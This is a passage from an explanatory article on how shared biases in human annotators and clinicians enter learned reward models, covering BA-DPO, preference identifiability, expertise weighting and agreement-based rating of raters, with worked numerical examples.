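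In one experiment, the researchers signed answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on pairs of answers. On average, they had a bias of about 1 towards names associated with women and a similar bias towards names associated with Black people. An annotator with a bias of 1 picks the answer with the favoured name 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal.

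Before training on these votes, the smaller of the two main language models gave women's names a probability of 0.50. Ordinary DPO raised this to 0.96, while BA-DPO raised it only to about 0.55. Across both attributes and both models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, and an AI judge found no loss in answer quality.

BA-DPO also recovered the differences between annotators, as the theorem predicts. Its estimates of their individual biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. But these estimates hardly helped correct the language model, since a version with one bias value for all annotators did almost as well. Another method, Group-DRO, gives more weight to the groups of annotators that the model fits worst. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift because it relies on disagreement between groups, which a shared bias doesn't cause.

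The votes cannot separate reward from shared bias, yet most of the preference ended up in the bias term. Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to how training unfolds. The bias term started at zero and learned quickly, while the language model started from its original state and changed slowly. When they made the language model learn four times as fast on the same votes, the share of the shift removed fell from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race.

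The method also depends on somebody naming the right attribute. When the researchers declared gender but not race, the model still gave Black-associated names a probability of 0.99, and the method removed only 28% of the gender shift. A developer who suspects that clinicians undervalue SGLT2 inhibitors could declare that. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer discovered the emergency doctors' excessive reliance on chest pain by comparing decisions with test results. A developer with only the decisions would have had to guess it.

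Someone must then choose an anchor, which determines how much of the shared preference counts as bias. By default, BA-DPO uses the original language model's rate of producing the attribute, but developers can set a different target. In models where DPO had raised the probability of women's names to 0.96, Ferrara and colleagues brought it back to 0.50 on average without any new votes. They also tried targets of 0.3 and 0.7 on one of these models and came within 0.07 and 0.04 of them, respectively. By their theorem, the same votes are compatible with all of these targets.

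One half is a sensible target for names, but there is no particular reason to think it is the right prescribing rate for a heart-failure drug. The current prescribing rate is no better, since it already includes the clinicians' error. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of anchor a normative decision, which is true for names, but the right anchor for a drug's effect on hospital admissions is a factual question that requires evidence about patients.

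The researchers also tested the method on MultiPref, a public dataset of judgments by 227 real annotators, this time declaring length as the attribute. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one in 73% of the judgments. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. The result for the larger model was similar.

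This experiment is closer to the clinical problem, because nobody planted the annotators' preference for longer answers and nobody knows how much of it is a mistake, since longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained model was still better at predicting the annotators' choices when the answers differed in length. Under DPO, the smaller model had an advantage of 13 percentage points on such pairs, and BA-DPO reduced it to 2 points or less. The model largely stopped rewarding length, but this doesn't show whether the annotators were wrong to prefer longer answers, because BA-DPO would have had the same effect if those answers had really been better.

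### Goals, false beliefs and habits

The BA-DPO theorem assumes that people choose according to a particular formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour could reveal about a person's goals without such an assumption. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs.

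Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is combined with a suitable planner, because we can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Clinicians who always refer may want the best for their patients and be right about how to achieve it. In principle, they may instead want the worst for their patients and be wrong every time about how to achieve it, or they may refer out of habit, with no goal. More observation can't show which explanation is true, because the proof holds even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

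One might reply that the simplest explanation is the most likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By that measure, "they want to do exactly what they do" is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. And if we reverse both the goals and the planner in the realistic explanation, we get one that is about as simple and has the opposite goals. Simplicity therefore favours the wrong kind of explanation or fails to choose. (The claim that realistic explanations are longer rests on informal arguments, not on a proof.)

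Their poker example is less strange than the case of clinicians who want to harm their patients. Alice calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one unlikely combination of cards could beat. She may want to win money and judge from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confident play has convinced her that his hand is better. Her goals in the two stories are opposite, but her beliefs about Bob's hand also differ, so she calls in both. Similarly, a clinician may refer a patient because she wrongly believes that the drug is dangerous, or because she knows it is safe but wants to avoid blame.

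The general result is a weak practical objection to learning from clinicians. Hardly anyone thinks that clinicians try to harm their patients, and assuming that they don't is enough to rule out the reversed goals. That assumption does not settle which of the two explanations in the table above is right, because the clinicians may sincerely want to help in both. The explanations differ over what the drug does. The narrower theorem of Ferrara and colleagues is the more serious problem for an AI adviser, because it still holds after we make sensible assumptions about the experts.

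Experts' decisions may not reveal a shared error even as the experts learn from experience. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly chooses between options and updates her beliefs correctly, but misperceives some of the results. They prove that her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user in a world with different success rates.

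Suppose a drug helps 80% of patients, but clinicians notice only three quarters of the successes. They will behave as if it helped 60%. If referral helps 70% and they notice every success, they will come to prefer referral. Something like this could happen with SGLT2 inhibitors, because nobody sees the hospital admissions that a drug prevents. Biechy and colleagues apply the same distortion to every option, but their reasoning also works when the distortion differs between options.

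Biechy and colleagues can detect confirmation bias by intervening. People with this bias discount bad results from an option they already trust. If an observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can miss a fixed misperception like the one in the drug example. A hospital also could not make a treatment fail on purpose, but it might try something similar with simulated patients.

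### Which assumptions would help?

Some methods make the problem solvable by assuming that experts do not all share an error. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that different people have different irrelevant preferences. If one clinician considers kidney function and the patient's accent, and another considers kidney function and the time of day, the method keeps kidney function because both clinicians consider it. They prove that the method can identify the relevant factors even if nobody has listed the irrelevant ones.

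The proof requires that no irrelevant factor influences every labeller, because such a factor, Ng and colleagues explain, "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one". The method could also miss cases where people give a relevant factor the wrong weight. For example, chest pain is a sign of a heart attack, so the method would keep it, along with the excessive weight that emergency doctors give it.

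We could also assume that we know what the experts want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a known reward makes it easier to infer people's beliefs from their choices, as with a player who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. If we assume that clinicians want only to keep patients out of hospital, frequent referrals suggest that they believe referral does this better than the drug. We cannot tell from their choices whether this belief is correct, because that depends on how well the drug works.

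The same work suggests experiments to observe how people's behaviour changes in a different environment. If a clinic stopped earning money from referrals and its clinicians began to prescribe the drug, that would be evidence that payment had influenced them. But a false belief about the drug could persist after the payment changed.

The most direct solution is to include some cases with known answers. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from people's behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest using a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased.

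Suppose that clinician 2 from the table reviews a set of cases in which the drug and a referral are known to be equally good, so that d = 0. If she chooses the drug in 18% of them, her bias is about −1.5. In ordinary cases, her decisions gave a sum of −0.5, so the true difference there must be

−0.5 − (−1.5) = 1

The drug is better after all. This calculation assumes that her bias is the same in the test as in practice, which may not hold if she knows someone is checking her answers. The known answers also have to come from clinical trials or patient outcomes, because a majority vote of her colleagues will contain the same error.

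## What does giving more weight to the most capable experts do to a shared error?

A developer who has no cases with known answers must still decide how much weight to give each clinician's decisions. Singh and colleagues give more weight to capable clinicians, which risks amplification bias. They write that if those clinicians share an error, perhaps because they trained in the same region or work in the same organisational culture, the reward model converges to it "faster than it would under uniform weighting".

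They neither prove nor simulate this. The statement also combines two claims, one about where the reward ends up and one about how quickly it gets there. An example with 100 clinicians shows that these need to be assessed separately.

### Twenty capable clinicians who are wrong

Suppose that a treatment is truly better than the alternative by 1, and that 100 clinicians each make one decision about it. Eighty of them are less capable. They perceive the difference correctly but choose noisily, with a slope of 0.5, so they accept the treatment 62% of the time. The other 20 are highly capable, with a slope of 2, but they share an error of −2. They perceive a difference of −1 and accept the treatment only 12% of the time. (With the earlier constants β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 2, these slopes belong to clinicians with κ = 0 and κ = 0.75.)

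On average, the 80 experts produce 49.8 accepts and 30.2 overrides, a margin of 19.6 in favour of the treatment. The other 20 produce 2.4 accepts and 17.6 overrides, a margin of 15.2 against it. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model weights all the decisions equally, so it is fitted to 52.2 accepts and 47.8 overrides. The logarithm of their ratio gives a reward gap of about 0.09, which puts the treatment barely ahead.

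Capability can enter the training as the slope in the choice formula, as a weight on each decision, or as both:

| How capability enters | Fitted reward gap (true gap: +1) | What the system recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: equal weights and one slope of 1 | +0.09 | The treatment |
| Slope only | −0.43 | The alternative |
| Weight only | −0.53 | The alternative |
| Slope and weight | −0.78 | The alternative |

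(The signs matter more than the exact sizes, because two of the fits assume a slope of 1 for everyone.)

The last row follows from the training objective of Singh and colleagues. A reward gap R fits best when the pulls of the two groups balance. Each group's pull is its size, times its weight, times its slope, times the difference between its actual and its predicted accept rate. If s(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the balance is

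80 × 0.5 × 0.5 × [0.62 − s(0.5R)] + 20 × 2 × 2 × [0.12 − s(2R)] = 0

The solution is R ≈ −0.78. At that value, the model predicts that the 80 less capable clinicians accept 40% of the time, which is 22 points too low. It predicts that the 20 capable ones accept 17% of the time, which is only 5 points too high.

In this case, equal weights would not have led to the error at all, so giving more weight to the most capable experts does more than speed it up. With capability in both places, it takes roughly a dozen decisions from this mix of clinicians for the fitted gap to be 95% likely to have the wrong sign. With equal weights, the margin is so thin that it takes about 1,200 decisions for the gap to be 95% likely to have the right sign.

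The less capable clinicians' mistakes do little harm here because they are random. A reward model cannot learn one clinician's quirks either, because its inputs include the patient and the action but not who decided. Ferrara and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models: training can build the annotators' average bias into the model's reward, but not individual deviations from that average. Expertise weighting gives the most capable clinicians more influence on the average, so an error confined to a fifth of the clinicians can enter the reward almost as if all of them held it.

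### Why capability counts twice

The slope alone gives capable clinicians more influence. If a clinician nearly always chooses the better option, each of her choices is strong evidence, so the fit moves further to accommodate it. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several studies that give each annotator a separate slope for reliability. If the slopes are correct, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting uses each decision about as efficiently as possible, so no further weight is needed.

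Singh and colleagues then multiply each decision's contribution by β again. When the reward gap is near zero, this gives a capable clinician's decision 16 times the influence of a less capable clinician's (2² against 0.5²), whereas the slope alone would give it 4 times. Their notation leaves some doubt about whether both the slope and the weight apply. They include κ in the choice formula but omit it from the probability inside the training objective, so a developer might apply the weight and leave out the slope. The reward would still have the wrong sign, as the third row of the table shows.

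Even under equal weights, capable clinicians have more influence per person because they are more consistent. The 20 override almost unanimously, while many of the other 80 clinicians' decisions cancel out. For small reward gaps, a group's influence is roughly proportional to its size times its slope. That gives 20 × 2 = 40 for the capable clinicians and 80 × 0.5 = 40 for the rest, so a fifth of the clinicians already have half the influence. Using the slope in the model raises the capable clinicians' share to 80%, and adding the weight raises it to 94%.

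Double counting also has a benefit. In the earlier example of suppression bias, β₁ had to be more than about three times β₀ before the 15 capable clinicians prevailed over the other 35. If capability counts twice, β₁ only has to exceed about 0.9 times β₀. A formula that seems to favor expertise mildly can therefore favor it strongly, which can help or harm.

### When everyone shares the error

If all 100 clinicians perceive a difference of −1, every scheme ends up wrong. The fit with equal weights and one slope gives a gap of −0.73, and the fits with the correct slopes give the perceived −1. This case lets us test the claim about speed, because the schemes differ in how soon they reach the same wrong recommendation.

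One way to measure speed is to count the decisions needed before the fitted gap has a 95% chance of pointing towards the error. For a single group with accept rate p, that number is approximately

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The less capable clinicians now accept 38% of the time, so about 42 of their decisions are needed. The capable clinicians accept 12% of the time, and three of their decisions are enough because there is a 96% probability that at least two will be overrides.

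A real system learns from both groups together. If 80% of the decisions come from less capable clinicians and 20% from capable ones, equal weights need about 19 decisions, while using the slope alone needs about 9. Singh and colleagues are therefore right that more capable clinicians should count for more, which in this example makes learning about twice as fast. Adding their weight to the slope counts expertise twice. It still takes about 9 decisions, and it needs about 24% more decisions than the slope alone to estimate the size of the gap equally precisely.

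The reason is that unequal weights waste data. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n weighted observations into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If one decision by a capable clinician counts as much as 4 by others, 100 decisions from this mix are worth 64 equally weighted ones. If it counts as much as 16, they are worth only 31, because the weighting discards most of the information in the other clinicians' 80 decisions. The loss can be worthwhile if the capable clinicians are more consistent, since each of their decisions then carries more information.

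Suppose instead that the system has misjudged who is more capable, and all 100 clinicians choose with the same slope of 0.5. With equal weights, the system then settles on the shared error after 42 decisions. Counting the supposedly capable clinicians four times as heavily raises this to 66, and counting them 16 times as heavily raises it to about 138. In this example, the 16-fold weighting is faster than equal weights only if the capable clinicians' true slope exceeds about 1.25, or two and a half times that of the others.

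Speed can also be measured in training steps on a fixed set of data. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, under gradient descent, a single bias parameter shared by m annotators is learned exactly m times faster than the average of m separate parameters, because every relevant judgment updates it. A treatment's reward is also a single quantity that everyone's decisions update, so a shared error should enter it early in training, with or without expertise weighting.

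For common decisions, the speed of learning matters less than the value the reward converges to, because 50 clinicians would soon produce enough data under either scheme. The difference between 9 and 19 decisions could matter for a rare combination of conditions that a clinic sees a few times a year.

### When weighting helps and when it harms

Let ω (omega) be the capable clinicians' share of the influence. Write b_C for their shared bias and b_L for that of the less capable. With plenty of data and fairly small reward gaps, the learned gap is approximately

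true gap + (1 − ω)b_L + ωb_C

Raising ω replaces some of the less capable clinicians' bias with the capable clinicians' bias. If both groups err in the same direction, this helps when the capable clinicians are less biased, harms when they are more biased, and leaves the endpoint unchanged when the two biases are equal. If the groups err in opposite directions, raising ω helps until the biases cancel, at ω = |b_L| / (|b_L| + |b_C|), and harms after that.

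In the example, b_L is 0 and b_C is −2, so any extra weight on the capable group does harm. The learned gap is about 1 − 2ω, which turns negative once ω, the capable group's share of the influence, exceeds one half. Equal weights already give that group about half of the influence, which explains why the treatment was only just ahead.

Accept and override decisions show only how the two groups' biases differ, so a developer cannot use them to check this condition. Suppose the treatment is truly worse by 1, the capable clinicians perceive this correctly, and the less capable have a bias of +2. The accept rates are again 62% and 12%. Equal weights then lead to the wrong recommendation, and a reward gap of −0.78 is close to the true gap.

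Evidence from outside the decisions is more favourable to weighting experts by experience. The more experienced experts appear to have been less biased, both among the emergency doctors whom Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied and in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But even a system that learned only from the most experienced radiologists would be learning from mostly wrong answers in the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

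The opposite case, in which the most capable are the most biased, rests on weaker evidence. Singh and colleagues' example of a skilled internist who refers every heart-failure patient out of habit is hypothetical. They also worry that a highly rated clinician might override a recommendation for a minority patient without a clinical reason. The system would treat this as a high-confidence preference and could learn to recommend different care for patients with the same condition. They leave to future research whether expertise weighting would amplify or reduce such biases. By the condition above, the answer depends on whether highly rated clinicians are more biased against minority patients than their colleagues.

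### One weight for two opposite failures

Suppression bias and amplification bias call for opposite weights. The table below shows whether the system reaches the right recommendation in each of the two examples, depending on how much weight a capable clinician's decision gets.

| Pull of one capable decision, compared with one less capable decision | 35 of 50 clinicians override a good drug because they lack confidence | The 20 most capable of 100 clinicians are wrong about a good treatment |
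|---|---|---|
| Equal | Wrong | Right |
| 2 times | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 times | Right | Wrong |
| 16 times | Right | Wrong |

To overcome suppression bias, a capable decision has to count more than 35/15 (about 2.3) times as much as another. In the other example, the treatment wrongly loses once a capable decision counts more than 19.6/15.2 (about 1.3) times as much. No single weight works in both examples, and a compromise of 2 fails in both. These numbers are invented, and others could leave a range of weights that works in both cases, but a developer would need to know the numbers to find that range.

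Singh and colleagues mention that a bounded formula, such as β₀ + β₁s(κ), could replace their linear one. This would limit amplification, but probably too much for their purposes. As κ rises from 0 to 1, s(κ) rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the most capable clinician's slope could be at most about 1.5 times that of the least capable. Even if capability counted twice, the most capable clinician would have less than 2.2 times the pull of the least capable. That is too little to rescue the drug in the first example, but it may be enough to lose the treatment in the second.

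A system built to Singh and colleagues' design would count all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, which would leave it open to suppression bias. As the weights then diverged, it would become more vulnerable to errors shared by the most capable clinicians. As a minimum safeguard, Singh and colleagues propose weighting overrides by a rough measure of capability, such as experience or credentials, and watching whether recommendations drift towards simpler actions. That check can detect suppression bias, which removes difficult treatments. But it would miss an excessive enthusiasm for a complicated treatment shared by the most experienced clinicians, because recommendations would then drift towards more complex actions.

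### Are a few good judges better than a crowd?

Research on forecasting offers some support for relying on fewer, more accurate people. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, examines averaging only the judges with the best records. One of their tests, described in the Duke University Fuqua School of Business article *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, used decades of forecasts by professional economists. The ten economists who had been most accurate over the previous five quarters were, on average, closer to the truth than the whole panel. Adding more forecasters to the ten made the average less accurate.

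A small group can do so well because the first few judges provide most of the benefit of averaging. Soll asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit into a 1.5-litre water bottle. A single guess is off by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35, and the mean of three by $30. The average of the whole class was $70, and the correct answer was $69.

The class did well because some guesses were too high and others too low, which researchers call bracketing the truth. If the select group shares an error of its own, as in the example of the 20 clinicians, using only that group excludes the people who could have balanced it.

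A crowd can be wrong and still be "wise" in a technical sense. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random, with odds that may favour skilled members. By this definition, crowds are wise under a wide range of conditions, even when their members are biased and correlated. The paper reanalyses a sports-betting experiment in which the information given to participants had made their predictions more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it was still better than its individual members. This is a good reason to average clinicians' judgments rather than rely on one star clinician, but averaging does not protect against an error they all share.

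Their other main result bears more directly on expertise weighting. The best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from those of the others, and sometimes a less skilled judge is a better addition than a more skilled one. Suppose that three capable judges each have a bias of −1 and independent random error with variance 1. The mean squared error of their average is 1 + 1/3, or 1.33. A fourth judge of the same kind lowers it to 1 + 1/4, or 1.25. Now add instead an unbiased but erratic judge whose random error has variance 4. Alone, this judge has a mean squared error of 4, twice that of any of the others. But the group's bias falls to −0.75, and its mean squared error becomes

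0.75² + (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/16 = 1.00

The erratic judge is the more useful addition, but expertise weighting would give this judge the least influence. This is because β measures how consistently people choose, not whether they err in the same direction as everyone else.

A better weighting scheme would account for both. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Budescu and Chen, scores forecasters by how much each contributes to the group's performance, drops those who make the group worse, and weights the rest by their contribution. This method was more accurate than unweighted averaging when 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events. Someone who is right when the rest of the group is wrong would score well.

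But Budescu and Chen could calculate these contributions because the events had known results, and the economists in the select-crowd study had track records measured against real economic data. Weaker signs of expertise can fail. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports that combining only the judgments of the 32 participants who described themselves as "extremely knowledgeable", about a tenth of the sample, gave worse predictions than combining everybody's. Participants with perfect scores on a 14-question knowledge test did no better than the full sample under simple voting. Singh and colleagues would base their first capability estimates on credentials, years of experience and specialty training. These may well be more informative than self-description, but nobody has shown that they identify clinicians with a smaller shared bias.

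Estimating reliable weights takes a fair amount of data, even when the answers are known. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman developed a test of whether a weighted average can be trusted to beat a simple one. They simulated ten judgments by each of two unbiased judges, one of whose errors had four times the variance of the other's. Weighting would have been right, but ten judgments each were too few to justify it (p = 0.34). When they applied the test to professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, statistically optimal weights became trustworthy after about 32 judgments per forecaster for inflation and about 48 for unemployment.

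An accept or override carries less information than a numerical forecast, so clinicians would probably need more cases than that, and a separate set for each domain. At the volume Singh and colleagues expect, a clinician reaches 48 responses within a day. The outcomes that could show which responses were right arrive weeks or months later, if at all.

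## What happens when capability is judged by agreement?

Singh and colleagues do not wait for outcomes before they rate clinicians. They estimate capability from the same accept and override decisions that train the reward model, by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and check how well it predicts each clinician's decisions in a domain. If it predicts them well, the clinician gets a high κ. If it predicts them badly, the clinician gets a low κ.
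2. Hold these ratings fixed and refit the reward model, with more weight on the clinicians who have high ratings.

The new reward model predicts some clinicians' decisions better than the old one did, so the ratings change, and the two steps repeat until the ratings and the reward model stop changing.

Suppose the current model ranks the SGLT2 inhibitor above a referral. An internist who starts the drug in nine of ten suitable patients gets a high capability rating, and a nurse practitioner who refers seven of ten gets a low one. The next fit gives more weight to the internist's decisions, which widens the drug's lead over referral. If the drug is better, both the learned reward and the ratings have become more accurate.

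Singh and colleagues argue that once the model has converged on the true reward, any overrides it still can't explain are "by definition, driven by non-reward factors (primarily capability)". But if the model has converged on the wrong reward, it also can't explain overrides by a clinician who is right where the model is wrong, and that clinician gets a low capability rating for them.

The first step also overrates clinicians who accept almost everything. The system recommends whichever action has the highest learned reward, so a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking agrees with the model about 95% of the time, more often than a careful internist who rejects one in eight. Singh and colleagues propose watching for clinicians whose responses hardly vary, which should catch the extreme cases.

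### Estimating error rates without the right answers

The alternating method goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), a paper on estimating how often each observer errs when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes their application as coding what doctors say about patients' histories.

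Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain the model in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Every patient has a true category that nobody observes. Every doctor has a table of error rates giving the chance of each answer for each true category. The estimation uses the current error rates to work out each patient's probable category, uses those categories to update the error rates, and repeats.

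Suppose that illness and health are equally common, and that the current estimates make doctor A right 90% of the time and doctors B and C right 60% of the time. A says that a patient is ill, while B and C say that she is healthy. The odds that she is ill are

(0.9/0.1) / [(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4)] = 9 / 2.25 = 4

or 80%, so one good doctor outweighs two mediocre ones. In effect, a doctor with accuracy p has a vote worth log[p/(1 − p)], which is 2.2 for A and 0.4 each for B and C. When the method next updates the error rates, this patient counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for A and 0.2 of one for B and for C.

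The calculation multiplies the doctors' odds because it assumes that doctors err independently of one another, given the patient's true condition. It must also assume that doctors are mostly right, because the model would fit the answers just as well if we relabelled every ill patient as healthy and every healthy one as ill, and changed each doctor's accuracy from p to 1 − p. The software by Pullin and colleagues uses a weak starting assumption that raters are right 60% of the time, which carries about as much weight as eight earlier observations.

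### Why agreement often tracks accuracy

When experts do err independently, a simple argument shows why the better ones agree more with their colleagues. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, consider questions with two possible answers. If an expert is right with probability pᵢ and a colleague with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

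agreement = pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

For two experts i and j compared with the same colleague, the difference in agreement is

(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1)

The second factor is positive whenever p exceeds one half. If a colleague is right 70% of the time, an expert with 90% accuracy agrees with her on 66% of cases, and one with 60% accuracy agrees on 54%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the better expert agrees with her less often than the weaker one does, on 42% of cases compared with 48%. The same reasoning applies to average agreement with a group, as long as the group's average accuracy is above one half.

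Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of decisions for which the correct answers were known:

| Decisions | People | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma on skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

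About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers. Good performers resembled one another, while poor performers made many different kinds of mistakes. This is a strong result for a method that needs no answer key, and it makes Singh and colleagues' rating step a reasonable default.

Similar methods also improve the training of language models. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a model on labels from many annotators and learn an expertise value e for each annotator at the same time. They treat each label as partly the model's own prediction and partly a random guess among K answers:

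P(label) = e × P(label according to the model) + (1 − e)/K

If an annotator's labels fit the model's predictions poorly, e falls and those labels lose influence.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. Across three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, it beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it made almost no difference.

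The learned expertise values also showed which annotators were reliable. In a simulation with four-choice science questions and annotators who were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, the values were 0.84, 0.02 and 0.02. The values for the less accurate annotators were too low, but the ranking was correct, as it was in all 15 such tests.

### When the best clinician is the one who disagrees

Suppose ten clinicians treat two kinds of case. In the ordinary cases, which make up 80% of the total, each clinician chooses the right action 90% of the time. In the other 20%, nine share a false belief and are each right only 10% of the time, while the tenth, a dissenter, is still right 90% of the time.

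The dissenter's overall accuracy is 0.90, and that of each of the others is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model fitted to everyone's decisions learns the right action in the ordinary cases and the wrong one in the difficult cases. The dissenter agrees with it 90% of the time in the ordinary cases but only 10% of the time in the difficult ones. That is 74% overall, compared with 90% for each of the other nine. Rating the experts by their agreement with the model therefore ranks the most accurate one last.

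To follow the procedure further, we can turn the ratings into weights with the log-odds formula above:

| Round | Weight of each of the nine | Weight of the dissenter | Weighted share of choices for the wrong action in difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 86% |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 86% |

In the second round, the dissenter's share of the total weight falls from 10% to 5%. The model still recommends the same action in each kind of case, so everyone's agreement with it stays the same. The weights therefore stop changing, and the error remains. Singh and colleagues rate clinicians by predicted probabilities and use a different weighting formula, so their numbers would differ, but the dissenter would still lose influence. Their system might also classify the dissenter's correct overrides as a lack of skill and offer help.

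These ten clinicians average about 76% accuracy, well above the 50% that Kurvers's argument requires. The argument fails because the nine make their mistakes on the same cases. If all ten kept their accuracies but erred independently, each of the nine would agree with colleagues 62% of the time on average, and the dissenter would agree 69% of the time. When the nine's errors coincide, the dissenter's agreement rate stays at 69%, but theirs rises to 81%.

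Kurvers and colleagues mention this limit. Agreement still predicted accuracy in nearly all of their simulations with correlated decisions, but they assumed that the correlation was the same for all people and all kinds of case. In their real data, the people who agreed most with others did better on "kind" cases, where the majority was right, but not on "wicked" cases, where the majority was wrong. Agreement still identified the most accurate people overall because most cases were kind.

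Rating clinicians separately for each kind of case sounds like a remedy, but it makes the problem worse. In the difficult cases, the dissenter would agree with the learned reward only 10% of the time. The log-odds formula then gives the dissenter a weight of −2.2, which turns each correct choice into evidence for the wrong action. (Singh and colleagues avoid negative weights, since their β never falls below β₀.)

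### Does a better starting point help?

If patient outcomes show that the learned reward is bad, Singh and colleagues propose discarding it and starting again with stronger prior assumptions about who is capable.

With nine clinicians against one, that restart would fail even if it began from everyone's true accuracy. The dissenter would have a weight of 2.2 against a combined 9.4 for the other nine, so the model would relearn the wrong action in the difficult cases. The dissenter's rating would then fall again. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the ratings far more unequal than the accuracies justify and hold them fixed.

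A larger minority has a better chance of leading the model to the right action. Suppose four of the ten clinicians dissent. If the procedure starts with equal weights, 58% of choices in the difficult cases favour the wrong action, and the new ratings raise that share to 71%. If it starts from the true accuracies, the four dissenters have a combined weight of 8.8, against 6.3 for the other six, and the model learns the right action. Each clinician's agreement with this model then equals their true accuracy, so the correct answer is also stable.

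The procedure finds one of the two answers, depending on its starting point. Running it from many starting points and keeping the best-fitting answer would not help, because the wrong reward matches 83.6% of all decisions and the right one matches only 80.4%.

### Did REALM's tests include a shared error?

REALM's simulations include systematic mistakes, but they do not reproduce the dissenter's situation. In one condition, annotators who err choose the next answer in the list four times as often as any other wrong answer, so their mistakes tend to coincide. In another, each annotator errs in a fixed way that differs from one annotator to the next.

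The closest test uses PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics with only two possible answers, so two annotators who both get a question wrong must give the same wrong answer. In the hardest setting, one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 10% of the time, which makes about 63% of all labels wrong. The two weaker annotators are much worse than random on two-answer questions, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random".

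After ordinary training on these labels, the largest model was 26% accurate, about half of what guessing would achieve. REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% achieved by training on correct labels.

Agreement among the annotators can't explain this success, because the two bad annotators agree with each other far more than with the good one. The language model had probably learned some physics before this training began, so the good annotator's labels fitted its predictions better from the start. REALM could then lower the ratings of the other two before the model learned their mistakes.

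Two further results fit this explanation. When Ghiasvand and colleagues made the expertise values adapt much more slowly in a medium-sized model, its accuracy on PIQA fell from 66% to 41%. When nine bad annotators joined the good one, REALM's accuracy fell to 44%. The Dawid–Skene method, which combined the labels without any knowledge of physics, followed the bad majority even with three annotators. A model trained on its combined labels scored 35%.

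A reward model that starts with no medical knowledge and learns only from clinicians' decisions would have the same limitation as the Dawid–Skene method. Starting from a model trained on medical literature might help, provided the literature does not contain the same error.

REALM's annotators also differ from the nine clinicians in that each is equally accurate on every question within a task. The simulations therefore never include people who are reliable on most questions and wrong together on the rest. Ghiasvand and colleagues list this fixed expertise as a limitation.

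### Confident people follow the consensus too

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) suggests that asking clinicians how sure they are would often fail to identify a dissenter who is right on the same cases. Participants working alone answered questions such as which of two irregular lines was longer, and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired the participants for analysis and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer.

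| | Questions that most people got right | Questions that most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident answer | 85.9% correct | 19.9% correct |
| Better of the two individuals | 82.5% correct | 26.6% correct |

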